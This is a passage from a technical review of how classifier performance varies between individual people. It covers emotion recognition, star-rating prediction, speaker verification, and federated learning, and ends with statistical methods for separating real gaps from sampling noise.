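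The inequality on podcasts, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe as moderate, looks more severe next to the limit of 0.33 for four classes. An average so close to that limit suggests that many speakers scored below chance. The limit for five classes is higher, at 0.38, yet the average Gini on the five-class child task was less than half the podcast average. Performance therefore varies more among the podcast speakers than among the children, and the number of classes can't explain why. Differences in how many clips each speaker has, and in which emotions those clips express, might explain it.

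Better models performed more equally across speakers only on the podcasts, and the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between performance and the Gini coefficient was −0.344 across 33 models, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0. Part of this correlation may also come from how the Gini is calculated. It divides by the mean, so a higher mean lowers it even if the gaps between speakers stay the same. On the child tasks, pooled UAR was almost unrelated to how equally a model performed across speakers.

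Newer and larger models were not consistently fairer either. On the two-class child task, larger models tended to be less equal. Inequality between speakers had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of parameters and 0.55 with the amount of computation. On the podcasts, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.25. All these numbers depend on which models the researchers chose and how they trained them. When they tuned the training settings for the five best podcast models, the UAR of one, a large version of HuBERT, rose from 0.570 to 0.624, so different settings could have changed the correlations too. The study did not include models that combine an audio encoder with a large language model, because few were available at the time.

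### Personalisation with a speech language model

Ihori, Yamane and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT tested a model of that kind in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) and reported per-speaker results. They also retested enrolment on a dataset that avoids several of the earlier problems. They recorded 800 people acting out seven emotions, with 50 clips of each emotion per person, so no speaker lacks an emotion and heavy users can't dominate the average. The 79 speakers in the test set were absent from training.

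Their own method gives the language model a few of the speaker's clips with their emotion labels, then has it label a new clip. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its parameters. Training included between zero and seven examples with randomly chosen emotions, so the model can work with whatever samples a user has, whereas the enrolment classifier of Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller needs a fixed set.

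| Method | Mean accuracy over speakers | Standard deviation | Worst speaker | Best speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no samples | 0.550 | 0.114 | 0.289 | 0.854 |
| Classifier, one neutral sample | 0.595 | 0.108 | 0.346 | 0.846 |
| Classifier, one sample per emotion | 0.626 | 0.109 | 0.346 | 0.866 |
| Language model, no samples | 0.664 | 0.113 | 0.374 | 0.900 |
| Language model, one sample | 0.698 | 0.099 | 0.411 | 0.911 |
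| Language model, one sample per emotion | 0.757 | 0.098 | 0.471 | 0.957 |

Enrolment again raised the average, in a different language and by more, but it did less to reduce the differences between speakers. The classifier's mean rose by 7.6 points and its worst score by 5.7, while the standard deviation barely changed. With the language model, seven samples raised the worst score by 9.7 points and reduced the standard deviation somewhat more, from 0.113 to 0.098. Accuracy for the best speaker was still about twice that for the worst. With 350 clips per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of less than 0.03, so most of the remaining spread reflects real differences between speakers.

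Neutral samples also helped here, whereas on the podcasts a neutral sample had reduced pooled UAR from 0.567 to 0.510. The recordings may explain the difference. Ihori and colleagues asked people to express each emotion as clearly as possible in a quiet room, so their neutral samples were reliably neutral. Podcast speech is less clear-cut, and the first clip labelled neutral may not represent how the speaker normally talks.

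The language model could benefit from samples even when none of them expressed the same emotion as the new clip. With six such samples, its mean accuracy was 0.740, compared with 0.752 when the researchers chose samples of six different emotions without regard to the new clip's emotion. So a user who can't provide an angry sample may still get better recognition of anger. Replacing the classifier with the language model, without any samples, raised mean accuracy from 0.550 to 0.664, a larger gain than the classifier got from full enrolment. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of personalisation, because the language model is much larger and has had far more training.

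### Fairness without knowing who is speaking

Enrolment requires knowing who is speaking, and many recordings lack that information. Chou, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *An Inter-Speaker Fairness-Aware Speech Emotion Regression Framework*, tried to reduce differences between speakers without using their identities. They grouped clips with similar voices, using a network trained to verify speakers, and used these groups in place of speaker names during training.

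Their model predicts three continuous ratings: valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). Besides rewarding accurate predictions, the training penalises differences between speakers in the average prediction. The penalty for k speakers is

(2/k) × (sum over speakers of |average prediction for everyone − average prediction for that speaker|)

This is demographic parity applied to individual speakers, not equal-performance fairness. As with demographic parity between groups, even a perfectly accurate model fails if some people really do sound happier than others. The human ratings of the podcast clips themselves show substantial differences between speakers, which makes them a useful reference point:

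| Trained to equalise | Valence accuracy | Valence gap between speakers | Arousal gap | Dominance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, for comparison | | 0.172 | 0.250 | 0.190 |
| Nothing | 0.259 | 0.285 | 0.344 | 0.331 |
| Men and women | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.342 | 0.331 |
| Speakers, using their identities | 0.266 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.226 |
| Voice clusters | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.261 | 0.236 |

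The ordinary model exaggerated the differences between speakers. Training with known speakers brought these differences close to those in the human ratings, and training with voice clusters worked nearly as well. Neither method much reduced accuracy, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the human ratings exactly. Equalising predictions for men and women had almost no effect on the gaps between individuals.

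The clusters worked less well on IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations between ten speakers, where they reduced the valence gap from 0.093 to 0.077 but raised the arousal gap from 0.048 to 0.061 and the dominance gap from 0.078 to 0.084. More than 80% of podcast speakers had their clips grouped in a single cluster. On IEMOCAP, only about half of a speaker's clips typically shared a cluster, possibly because the voice embeddings also vary with emotion. The podcast test excluded anyone with fewer than 32 clips, so it doesn't show whether the method works for people with little data. Chou and colleagues report accuracy only for all speakers together, so it's unclear whether predictions became more accurate for the people the original model served worst.

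## Do other classification tasks show the same gaps?

Wide gaps between people also appear when classifiers predict star ratings from reviews, check a speaker's identity or learn from data on many users' devices. Researchers agree less about the causes. Several methods designed to help the worst-served people failed to do so, and some people may seem hard to recognise only because of one bad recording.

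### Predicting star ratings

One task in *WILDS* is to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews, from one to five. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the main test set has reviews by 1,334 other people. Another test set has held-back reviews by 626 of the training reviewers, so researchers can compare how well a model does on familiar and new reviewers.

The benchmark's creators trained DistilBERT, a small language model, in the ordinary way on all the training reviews. They also tried four methods that might have helped the reviewers with the lowest scores:

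| Training method | What it does | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises the average error | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| CORAL | Makes the model's internal features look statistically alike for all reviewers | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Seeks features for which one classifier is best for every reviewer | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| Group DRO | Concentrates on the groups with the highest error | 70.0% | 53.3% |
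| Reweighting | Gives rare star ratings more weight | 68.6% | 52.0% |

With ordinary training, the model made about 40 correct predictions out of 75 for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% (nine correct) to 100%, though chance accounts for part of this spread because there are so few reviews per person. All four alternative training methods lowered both average and 10th-percentile accuracy. Since reweighting didn't help, the results suggest that the rarity of some star ratings doesn't fully explain the gap.

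Having a reviewer's own writing in the training set helped only a little. For familiar reviewers, who had each contributed at least 75 training reviews, the average was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points. The gap for new reviewers was 18.1 points. This may be because DistilBERT's only input is the text of a review. Even if its training data includes a hundred reviews by someone who gives four stars where others would give five, it can't identify another review as that person's.

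*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) develops this explanation. Posterior drift means that the most likely label for the same text differs from person to person. In an example taken from a study of sentiment in sentences about ageing, five people rated the same sentence about old people's appearance. Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A classifier given only the sentence must give the same answer for all five, so it can be right for at most two of them.

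They also prove how much a classifier can gain from information about the person. Suppose the best label for a given text and person is always more probable than the runner-up by at least γ. Suppose also that, for two people who might have written the same text, the best labels differ with probability at least ε. Then

reduction in the lowest achievable error rate ≥ γε/2

If γ is 0.4 and ε is 0.3, the information yields a gain of at least six percentage points. This bound applies to the best possible classifiers, so a real model trained on limited data may gain less.

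For the Amazon task, Zhu and colleagues added 20 other reviews by the same person to the model's input, without their star ratings. They used a different language model that can read longer texts. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4% (±0.8 points for each 10th-percentile figure). Each reviewer has 75 test reviews, so the 1.3-point gain at the 10th percentile amounts to about one more correct prediction. In four further comparisons, where they trained only a small classifier on top of an existing language model, the gain at the 10th percentile ranged from zero to 1.7 points.

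Other attempts to raise the 10th percentile have achieved even less. LISA, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the previous best method, raised it from 54.2% to 54.7% but lowered the average from 72.0% to 70.7%.

The small gain doesn't rule out differing rating habits as the main cause, because unrated reviews show how people write but not how they turn opinions into star ratings. Past reviews with their ratings would show this more directly, much like the labelled voice samples in emotion recognition.

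Adding a profile of the person who had judged the sentence had a far larger effect on the sentences about ageing, raising accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. That is a surprisingly large gain from demographic information, but the profile has 12 fields, including income, politics and living situation, so it may come close to identifying an individual. If the same people appear in training and testing, the model could learn how each of them tends to judge sentences instead of anything general about groups such as older or younger readers. Zhu and colleagues report only average accuracy for this task, so it's unclear how much accuracy improved for the people with the lowest scores.

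*WILDS* suggests another explanation, which personal information wouldn't fix. Some people may write reviews that don't reveal their rating. For example, "Arrived on Tuesday, fits my kitchen" could accompany three stars or five. *WILDS* couldn't distinguish this difficulty from a failure of the model, because that would have required training on the low-scoring reviewers alone, and there were too few reviews per person. The dataset also includes only people with at least 150 reviews after filtering, so the results don't show how well the model works for people who rarely post reviews.

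### Goats, lambs and wolves in speaker verification

A speaker verification system decides whether a recording comes from a particular person. A bank might use one to check callers' identities. The system compares the caller's speech with a stored model of the customer's voice and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a threshold. Rejecting the real customer is called a miss, and accepting somebody else is called a false alarm.

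Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, named four types of speaker according to the errors they cause:

| Type | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | The system works normally | |
| Goats | The system often fails to recognise them | The goats, who can't get in |
| Lambs | Other people's voices easily pass for theirs | The lambs, whose accounts are exposed |
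| Wolves | Their voices easily pass for other people's | The people they are mistaken for |

In the study, a wolf was someone whose voice scored highly against many other people's models. The recordings were ordinary telephone conversations, so a speaker could be a wolf without intending to deceive anyone.

These types complicate the idea of per-person performance. A single accuracy figure for each customer would mix misses with false alarms, but a customer who can't log in has a different problem from one whose account is easy to break into. A false alarm also involves two people, and the one whose voice causes it may not be the one it harms.

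Doddington and colleagues looked for goats, lambs and wolves in data from a 1998 competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. To limit differences due to equipment, they used only recordings of women made with the same type of telephone microphone. They tested whether similarity scores depended on who was speaking. The test for goats used 39 women's scores against their own voice models, and the tests for lambs and wolves used 219 women's scores against one another's models. In all three tests, the differences between speakers were significant at the 1% level.

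But the speakers didn't fall into separate classes. Doddington and colleagues think everyone is probably goatish, lambish or wolfish to some degree. Lambish speakers tended slightly to be wolfish too (a correlation of 0.26), while goatishness appeared unrelated to either trait. They also note that some of the differences could come from people's phones rather than their voices.

Their most striking result is that the most goat-like 25% of speakers accounted for 75% of misses, but this figure rests on only about five misses. The data contained 535 trials in which the recording and the voice model belonged to the same person, and the researchers set the threshold so that the system missed 1% of them. Five misses can involve at most five of the 39 women (13%), so they would be concentrated in a small group even if every woman were equally easy to recognise. The researchers also ranked the women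 using the same scores that produced the misses. The significance tests are therefore better evidence that goats exist than the 75% figure is.

### Do modern systems still have goats?

Harrington, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, tested four types of system on the same 160 phone recordings of 48 British men. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. They also counted the speakers for whom a threshold could separate all correct matches from all incorrect ones.

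| System, oldest to newest | Equal error rate, all speakers pooled | Speakers separated perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| GMM-UBM | 44.5% | 1 of 48 |
| i-vector | 23.5% | 13 of 48 |
| x-vector | 3.0% | 38 of 48 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 7.0% | 33 of 48 |

The x-vector system worked best, though the researchers suspect that narrow-band telephone audio put the newest system at a disadvantage. Of the ten men the x-vector system couldn't separate perfectly, nine had error rates between 0.21% and 2.87%, and the tenth had a rate of 27.92%.

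These individual rates may understate the errors the system would make in use, because each is measured at the threshold that suits that speaker, and a bank would normally apply one threshold to everybody. This is why the pooled rate of 3.0% can be higher than the average of the 48 individual rates, which is at most about 1.1%.

The same men tended to be difficult for every system. The rank correlation between speakers' results on one generation of system and the next was between 0.48 and 0.80. This is weaker evidence for goats than it seems, because all four systems processed the same recordings, and a noisy recording can cause trouble for every system even when the speaker's voice is not unusual.

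Harrington and colleagues found signs of this. Eight of the ten difficult men had three recordings each, and for each of the eight, two recordings matched each other well while the third matched neither. The problem recordings differed from the others in some combination of background noise, voice quality and vocal effort. The man with the 27.92% error rate was one of the eight. He contributed only three comparisons between recordings of his own voice, and two of those involved the problem recording, so a fourth recording might show that he is a sheep.

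Each of the other two difficult men was confused mostly with one other speaker. One had four incorrect matches that scored too highly, three of them with the same person, and the other had nine, eight of them with the same person. Each man sounds like a particular speaker in the test, so neither fits Doddington and colleagues' description of a lamb, whose voice is easy for a randomly chosen speaker to match.

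A speaker's voice can still affect how well a speaker recognition system performs. In *Exploring individual speaker behaviour within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system*, Hughes, Xu and colleagues (2024) varied which speech sounds an x-vector system received. Including vowels generally improved performance, but some speakers' results stayed about the same whatever sounds were used.

### How wolves distort a threshold

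Wolves also make it hard to know how secure a system is. Developers usually set the threshold by comparing everyone in a calibration set with everyone else. A set of 1,000 people yields 499,500 pairs, but each person appears in 999 of them, so a single wolf can raise hundreds of scores at once. This makes estimates of very low false-alarm rates less reliable than they would be if the pairs were independent.

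Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, works out how much this matters. Let m be the number of people and α the target false-alarm rate. Let κ measure how much false-alarm rates vary from person to person, as the variance of those rates divided by their squared mean. Compared with a calculation that treats all pairs as independent, the uncertainty in the estimated rate is larger by a factor of

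√(1 + 2(m − 2)κα/(1 − α))

With 1,000 people, a target of one false alarm in 1,000 and a κ of 4, the factor is 3, so the 499,500 pairs contain only as much information as about 55,000 independent pairs.

Khazem proposes a test that sets a higher threshold for wolves. When two new items arrive, the system also compares each of them with every item in the calibration set. It accepts the new pair only if few pairs, old or new, score as high. An item that resembles everything produces many high scores, so it needs a higher score to pass. With 1,000 calibration items and a target rate of one in 100,000, no wolf would have a false-alarm rate above 0.5%.

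In his experiments, a standard statistical bound that should have kept the false-alarm rate within its target for 95% of calibration sets failed for up to 55% of them. He tested images of subjects such as products, birds, cars and landmarks. The mathematics applies equally to voices, but the size of the problem there depends on how much real speakers vary.

### Learning across many devices

Federated learning was an early source of per-user reporting because the data are already divided by user. In each round, a server sends the current model to a sample of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes, and the server averages them into a new shared model. The standard version is called FedAvg.

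*LEAF* (2018) is a benchmark that divides its data according to who produced them:

| Dataset | What counts as a device | Devices | Mean examples per device | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | A writer | 3,550 | 227 | 89 |
| Sent140, tweets | A Twitter user | 660,120 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Shakespeare, lines from plays | A speaking role | 1,129 | 3,743 | 6,212 |

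According to *Towards Effective Device-Aware Federated Learning* (2019), *LEAF* reports accuracy at the 10th and 90th percentiles of devices, along with an overall accuracy that gives more weight to devices with more test data.

Percentiles are much more informative for the datasets with many examples per person. A sample of 227 characters from one writer is enough to estimate the model's accuracy for that writer reasonably well, but its accuracy for a Twitter user with two tweets can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The 10th percentile for Sent140 would therefore be a poor guide to which users the model really fails.

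In 2020, Tian Li and colleagues proposed changing what the shared model tries to achieve. Write F_k for the average loss on device k, a measure of how wrong the model is there, and p_k for the device's weight. Their q-fair objective is to minimise

[1/(q + 1)] × Σ_k p_k F_k^(q+1)

At q = 0 this is the ordinary weighted average. For larger q, the objective multiplies each device's influence on the model by F_k^q. If two devices have equal weights and one has twice the loss, its influence is doubled relative to the other's at q = 1 and quadrupled at q = 2. As q grows, the objective focuses more on the device with the highest loss. The parameter works much like α in Atkinson's welfare function, except that it applies to errors, where higher values are worse.

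Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, compared this approach with 12 other existing methods and one of their own. These are some of the results on FEMNIST:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Best tenth of clients | Worst tenth of clients | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, plain averaging | 57.0% | 77.6% | 30.5% | 0.136 |
| q-FedAvg, the q-fair objective | 55.5% | 77.4% | 29.8% | 0.137 |
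| AFL, minimises the worst loss | 54.8% | 77.4% | 30.1% | 0.137 |
| FedAvgM, averaging with momentum | 65.5% | 84.3% | 40.8% | 0.125 |
| CRAFT | 70.6% | 87.8% | 47.4% | 0.115 |

A client here is one participating device. The two methods that aim directly at fairness did slightly worse than plain averaging for the worst tenth of clients. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous round's change, raised the result for the worst tenth by more than ten points, although it has no fairness goal. Similarly, in the Amazon results, group DRO targeted the worst-served groups but did not improve the 10th-percentile result. However, the q-FedAvg figures come from the developers of a competing method, and its performance depends on q and other settings.

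CRAFT, the method Wang and colleagues propose, looks for model changes that help every participating client. Suppose a model has two parameters. Nine clients want to change them by (1, 0), and a tenth wants (−1, 1). The average is (0.8, 0.1), and its dot product with the tenth client's preferred change is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7. A negative dot product means the two changes conflict, so the average would probably make the model worse for the tenth client. A change of (1, 2) has a dot product of 1 with the change the nine clients want and −1 + 2 = 1 with the tenth's, so a small step in that direction should help all ten. Among the changes that meet this kind of requirement, CRAFT chooses the one closest to the previous round's change.

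The requirement covers only the clients in a given round. On FEMNIST, each round included ten of 1,000 clients, so it could still harm any of the others. The final gap was also large, with the best tenth of clients 40 points above the worst tenth, compared with 47 under plain averaging.

It's unclear how much we can learn about real people from these figures. Wang and colleagues say they used a random procedure to give clients very different mixes of classes, but they don't say whether each FEMNIST client is still a single writer. The clients are certainly artificial on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The procedure gives many of these clients pictures from only one or two classes. If a client has only trucks, its accuracy equals the model's recall for trucks, so the spread between clients partly reflects which classes the model often gets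 wrong. Under plain averaging, the worst tenth of CIFAR-10 clients had an accuracy of 1.5%.

*FedPCD* (2026) reports further progress on the same kind of artificial clients. With 5% of clients taking part in each round on CIFAR-10, its worst client had an accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 0.0% for AFL. It also had the highest mean accuracy and the lowest standard deviation of the methods tested. But with 10% of clients taking part on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, an older method, FedLF, had a lower mean but higher accuracy for the worst tenth of clients (65.73% against 63.22%). Some of the methods with the smallest gaps between clients stayed near the 10% accuracy expected by chance.

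### Telling the causes apart

A low score can come from scarce data, unusual behaviour, different labelling habits or a weak signal. These causes call for different remedies, so a developer can learn something about the cause by seeing which change raises a person's score:

| Cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Training on more examples from that person or similar people |
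| Unusual behaviour | Showing the model how that person normally sounds or writes |
| Different labelling habits | Showing it how that person uses the labels |
| Weak signal | A better recording, a different sensor or a different task |

Scarce data seems to explain only a small part of the Amazon gap, since reviewers with dozens of reviews in the training set still differed from one another almost as much as new ones did. But that comparison covers only prolific reviewers, and scarce data could matter more for everyone else.

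Unusual behaviour and labelling habits are easy to confuse because the same remedy can address both. In emotion recognition, a labelled sample of a speaker's anger gives the model information about both the speaker's voice and what raters call angry in that voice. A neutral sample gives less information about labels, so the acted Japanese recordings, where one neutral sample raised accuracy, are better evidence that unusual voices cause errors. To separate the two causes in star ratings, a developer could compare the effect of adding someone's past reviews with and without their stars.

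Brain-computer interfaces often rely on weak signals. Many record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, but the skull and scalp weaken and blur it. A classifier then uses the recordings to predict, for instance, whether the user is imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. For some users, the two kinds of recording differ so little that accuracy stays close to 50%, the chance level. If the recordings contain no usable difference, more training data or a better classifier can't help, but another sensor or mental task might.

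Problem recordings in speaker verification suggest that a person's signal can also be weak on one occasion and clear on the next. Harrington and colleagues note that developers can control factors such as background noise and vocal effort and test their effect. Re-recording low-scoring speakers under better conditions would show whether the low scores come from the speakers or the recordings.

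## How much of a measured gap between people is chance?

Some of the gap between people's scores always comes from chance, because evaluators compute each score from a limited number of examples. This sampling noise can account for almost none of the gap or all of it, depending on how many examples each person supplied and how large the real differences are.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of labelling any example correctly, whoever it comes from. Someone who supplies 20 examples will get 14 correct labels on average but may well get 12 or 17, just as 20 coin tosses often give more or fewer than ten heads. The typical size of this variation is the standard error. With true accuracy p and n examples, it is

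SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/20) ≈ 0.10

Among 100 such people, about five would score 50% or less and three or four would score 90% or more, although the classifier works equally well for all of them.

When true accuracies also differ, each observed score is the person's true accuracy plus a random error. The error is zero on average and unrelated to the true accuracy, so the two variances add up:

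observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Suppose each person has 20 examples, average accuracy is 0.7, and the observed standard deviation of accuracy across people is 0.15. The observed variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and nearly half of it, about 0.0105, is sampling variance. That leaves a true variance of 0.0120, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. With 200 examples per person, the same real differences would give an observed standard deviation of 0.114, and the correction would hardly matter.

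### The lowest score and the range

Noise distorts the minimum and the range most, because each depends on the most extreme results. The more people an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that somebody had a very unlucky set of examples. These are the expected results when everyone has a true accuracy of 0.70 and supplies 20 examples:

| People tested | Lowest score | Highest score | Range | Standard deviation |
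|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who compared the ranges of two systems, one tested on ten people and the other on 1,000, would think the second was much less fair. The standard deviation contains noise too, but it doesn't grow with the number of people.

Noise can also make a useless remedy look effective. In this example, the worst-scoring tenth of people would have an average accuracy of about 0.51. If a developer changed nothing and tested the same people on new examples, their average would rise to about 0.70. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To avoid mistaking it for improvement, a developer can use one set of examples to find the lowest scorers and another to measure whether they improved.

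Fixed thresholds are unreliable for the same reason. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes audits of classifiers trained on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, using 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets. Under a common rule, a classifier violates demographic parity when acceptance rates differ by more than 0.1. For one small subgroup, the difference exceeded 0.1 in roughly half of the splits, so the result of the audit depended on how the data happened to be split.

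### What remains of the gap in Amazon reviews

On the star-rating task in *WILDS*, noise explains little of the gap between reviewers. Each reviewer has 75 test reviews and the average accuracy is 71.9%, so the standard error is √(0.719 × 0.281/75) = 0.052. In a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. If the model worked equally well for every reviewer, the 10th percentile would therefore be about

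0.719 − 1.28 × 0.052 = 0.65

The benchmark's creators made a similar calculation and got 65.4%. The 10th percentile they observed was 53.8%.

It is tempting to conclude that noise accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap between the average and the 10th percentile, and real differences for the other 11.6. That understates the real differences, because variances add up but distances from the mean don't. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, a 10th percentile 0.181 below the mean implies a standard deviation of 0.181/1.28 = 0.141. Removing the noise leaves √(0.141² − 0.052²) = 0.131, so the 10th percentile of true accuracy would be about

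0.719 − 1.28 × 0.131 = 0.55

By this estimate, noise lowered the 10th percentile by only about one point. With more than 1,300 reviewers, noise alone would spread the scores from about 54% to 88%, but the actual scores ranged from 12% to 100%. The correction can't show why reviewers differ.

### Rare and missing classes

UAR is usually noisier than accuracy because a class with few examples counts as much as one with many. If rₖ is a person's recall for class k and nₖ is the number of examples, the sampling variance of that person's UAR is

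(1/K²) × [r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + … + r_K(1 − r_K)/n_K]

If a child in FAU-AIBO has the average number of clips in each of the five classes and a recall of 0.4 on each class, the standard error of the child's average recall is about 0.046. Half of the sampling variance comes from the nine joyful or affectionate clips, which are less than 3% of the total. With Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller's baseline emotion classifier, the scores of the 25 children had a standard deviation of 0.132, and removing this much sampling noise leaves 0.124. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because children with fewer clips than average in the rare classes have much noisier scores.

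Noise could matter far more for Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller's podcast speakers, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.200 under the baseline. The score of a speaker with three clips of each of the four emotions has a standard error of about 0.14. If that were typical, noise would account for about half of the variance. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller did not correct for noise, and nobody else can do so from their published results, which don't give the number of clips per speaker and emotion.

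A speaker who never shows an emotion creates a different problem, because recall for that emotion doesn't exist. Suppose a classifier has the same recall for every speaker: 0.9 for neutral, 0.7 for happy, 0.5 for sad and 0.4 for angry clips. An evaluator could average over only the emotions a speaker shows, or count recall as 0 for the missing ones:

| Emotions the speaker shows | UAR over emotions present | UAR with 0 for missing emotions |
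|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neutral and happy | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Sad and angry | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Neutral only | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The classifier works equally well for all four speakers, but their scores differ widely under either rule. More clips of the same emotions wouldn't narrow these differences, so they aren't sampling noise and the variance correction doesn't remove them. The chance level also differs when the evaluator averages only over the emotions present: it is 0.25 for someone who shows all four emotions and 0.50 for someone who shows two.

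One solution is to compare speakers on one emotion at a time and leave out those with too few clips of it. Another is to compare each speaker's UAR with the UAR expected from recall across all speakers on the same emotions. For the speaker with only neutral and happy clips, the expected and actual UAR would both be 0.80, so the difference would be zero. Leaving out every speaker with a missing emotion would also make the scores comparable, but the results would then describe only people with a lot of varied data.

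### Correcting the spread

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied how chance affects measured gaps between groups. They tested six measures of disparity, including the largest gap, the variance and the generalized entropy index that Speicher and colleagues use, and found that all six were too high on average. In one simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between five and 150 groups. With more groups, each group was smaller and the measures exaggerated the disparity more.

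The same mathematics applies to individuals if each "group" is one person's set of examples. The corrected estimate takes four steps:

1. Compute each person's score yᵢ and the variance of the scores, dividing by N − 1.
2. Estimate each person's sampling variance as yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/nᵢ.
3. Subtract the average of these sampling variances from the variance in step 1.
4. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.

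The statistician William Cochran published this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine results from many medical trials use it to estimate how much the trials differ beyond chance.

This method needs care when people have few examples. The formula in step 2 gives values that are too low on average, by a quarter for someone with four examples. Dividing by nᵢ − 1 instead of nᵢ fixes this. Step 4 raises the estimate slightly, so a result just above zero isn't evidence of a real gap.

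Lum and colleagues also show that the usual way of computing a confidence interval fails here. Bootstrapping treats the data as if they were the whole population. For each person, the evaluator draws nᵢ examples at random from that person's own nᵢ examples, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The evaluator then recomputes the spread, repeats the procedure many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. But each redrawn score contains two rounds of noise, one from the original sample and one from the redrawing. Its sampling variance is

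2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

which is almost double the original. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts this larger amount from the variance in each redrawn dataset. They tested it on 100 simulated groups with 50 examples per group on average. A valid 95% interval should contain the true variance about 95% of the time:

| True performance | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
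|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all groups | 50 each | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 for all groups | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 0.1 to 0.9 | 50 each | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The double correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that recall for high earners differed between racial groups and between age groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero in both cases, so equal recall could not be ruled out.

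These corrections assume that each person's examples are independent. Speech data often break this assumption because clips from one recording share the same microphone and background noise. A hundred clips from a single bad recording contain much less information about a speaker than the formula implies, so the corrected spread is still too high. In Harrington and colleagues' speaker verification results, for example, one bad recording could make a man seem hard to recognise.

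### Shrinking individual scores

Subtracting the noise gives a better estimate of the spread but doesn't improve anyone's own score. Shrinkage does this by moving each score towards the average, and it moves scores based on few examples furthest. With A for the true variance between people and σᵢ² for the sampling variance of person i's score,

estimate = [A/(A + σᵢ²)] × own score + [σᵢ²/(A + σᵢ²)] × average

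Suppose A is 0.0120, the average score is 0.70, and someone scores 0.45 on 20 examples, which gives a sampling variance of about 0.0105. That score gets a weight of 0.53, and the estimate is 0.57. If the score came from 200 examples, its weight would be 0.92 and the estimate 0.47.

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested a version of this method on language models. They estimated accuracy on individual topics, using a prediction from other topics instead of a plain average. Across their multiple-choice datasets, squared error averaged about 30% lower than for the raw scores. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, although some contained the true value a little less often than they should. They did not study people, for whom the gain would depend on how much they vary and how much data each person supplies.

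Shrinkage assumes that a person with little data probably resembles everyone else. In one simulation in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on educational testing, a method with heavy shrinkage had an average error of 6.81 points for subgroups with three or fewer pupils, compared with 19.28 for a method that shrinks less. The paper attributes the smaller error largely to the simulation's design, which placed the true averages of those subgroups near the overall average. But if a speaker has few clips and their anger sounds like no one else's, shrinkage will make the classifier's performance for them look better than it is.

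An evaluator shouldn't use shrunken scores to measure inequality either, because they understate how much accuracy varies between people. In the case with 20 examples per person, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for the raw scores and only 0.08 for the shrunken scores.

For measures such as the 10th percentile, it is better to estimate the whole distribution of true accuracies. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves that this can work even when there are too few trials to estimate any one person's accuracy well. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that choosing the distribution that makes the data most probable is as accurate as any method can be when there are very many people with few trials each. The error in the estimated distribution then shrinks in proportion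 to 1/t, where t is the number of trials per person, compared with 1/√t for the error in a raw score.

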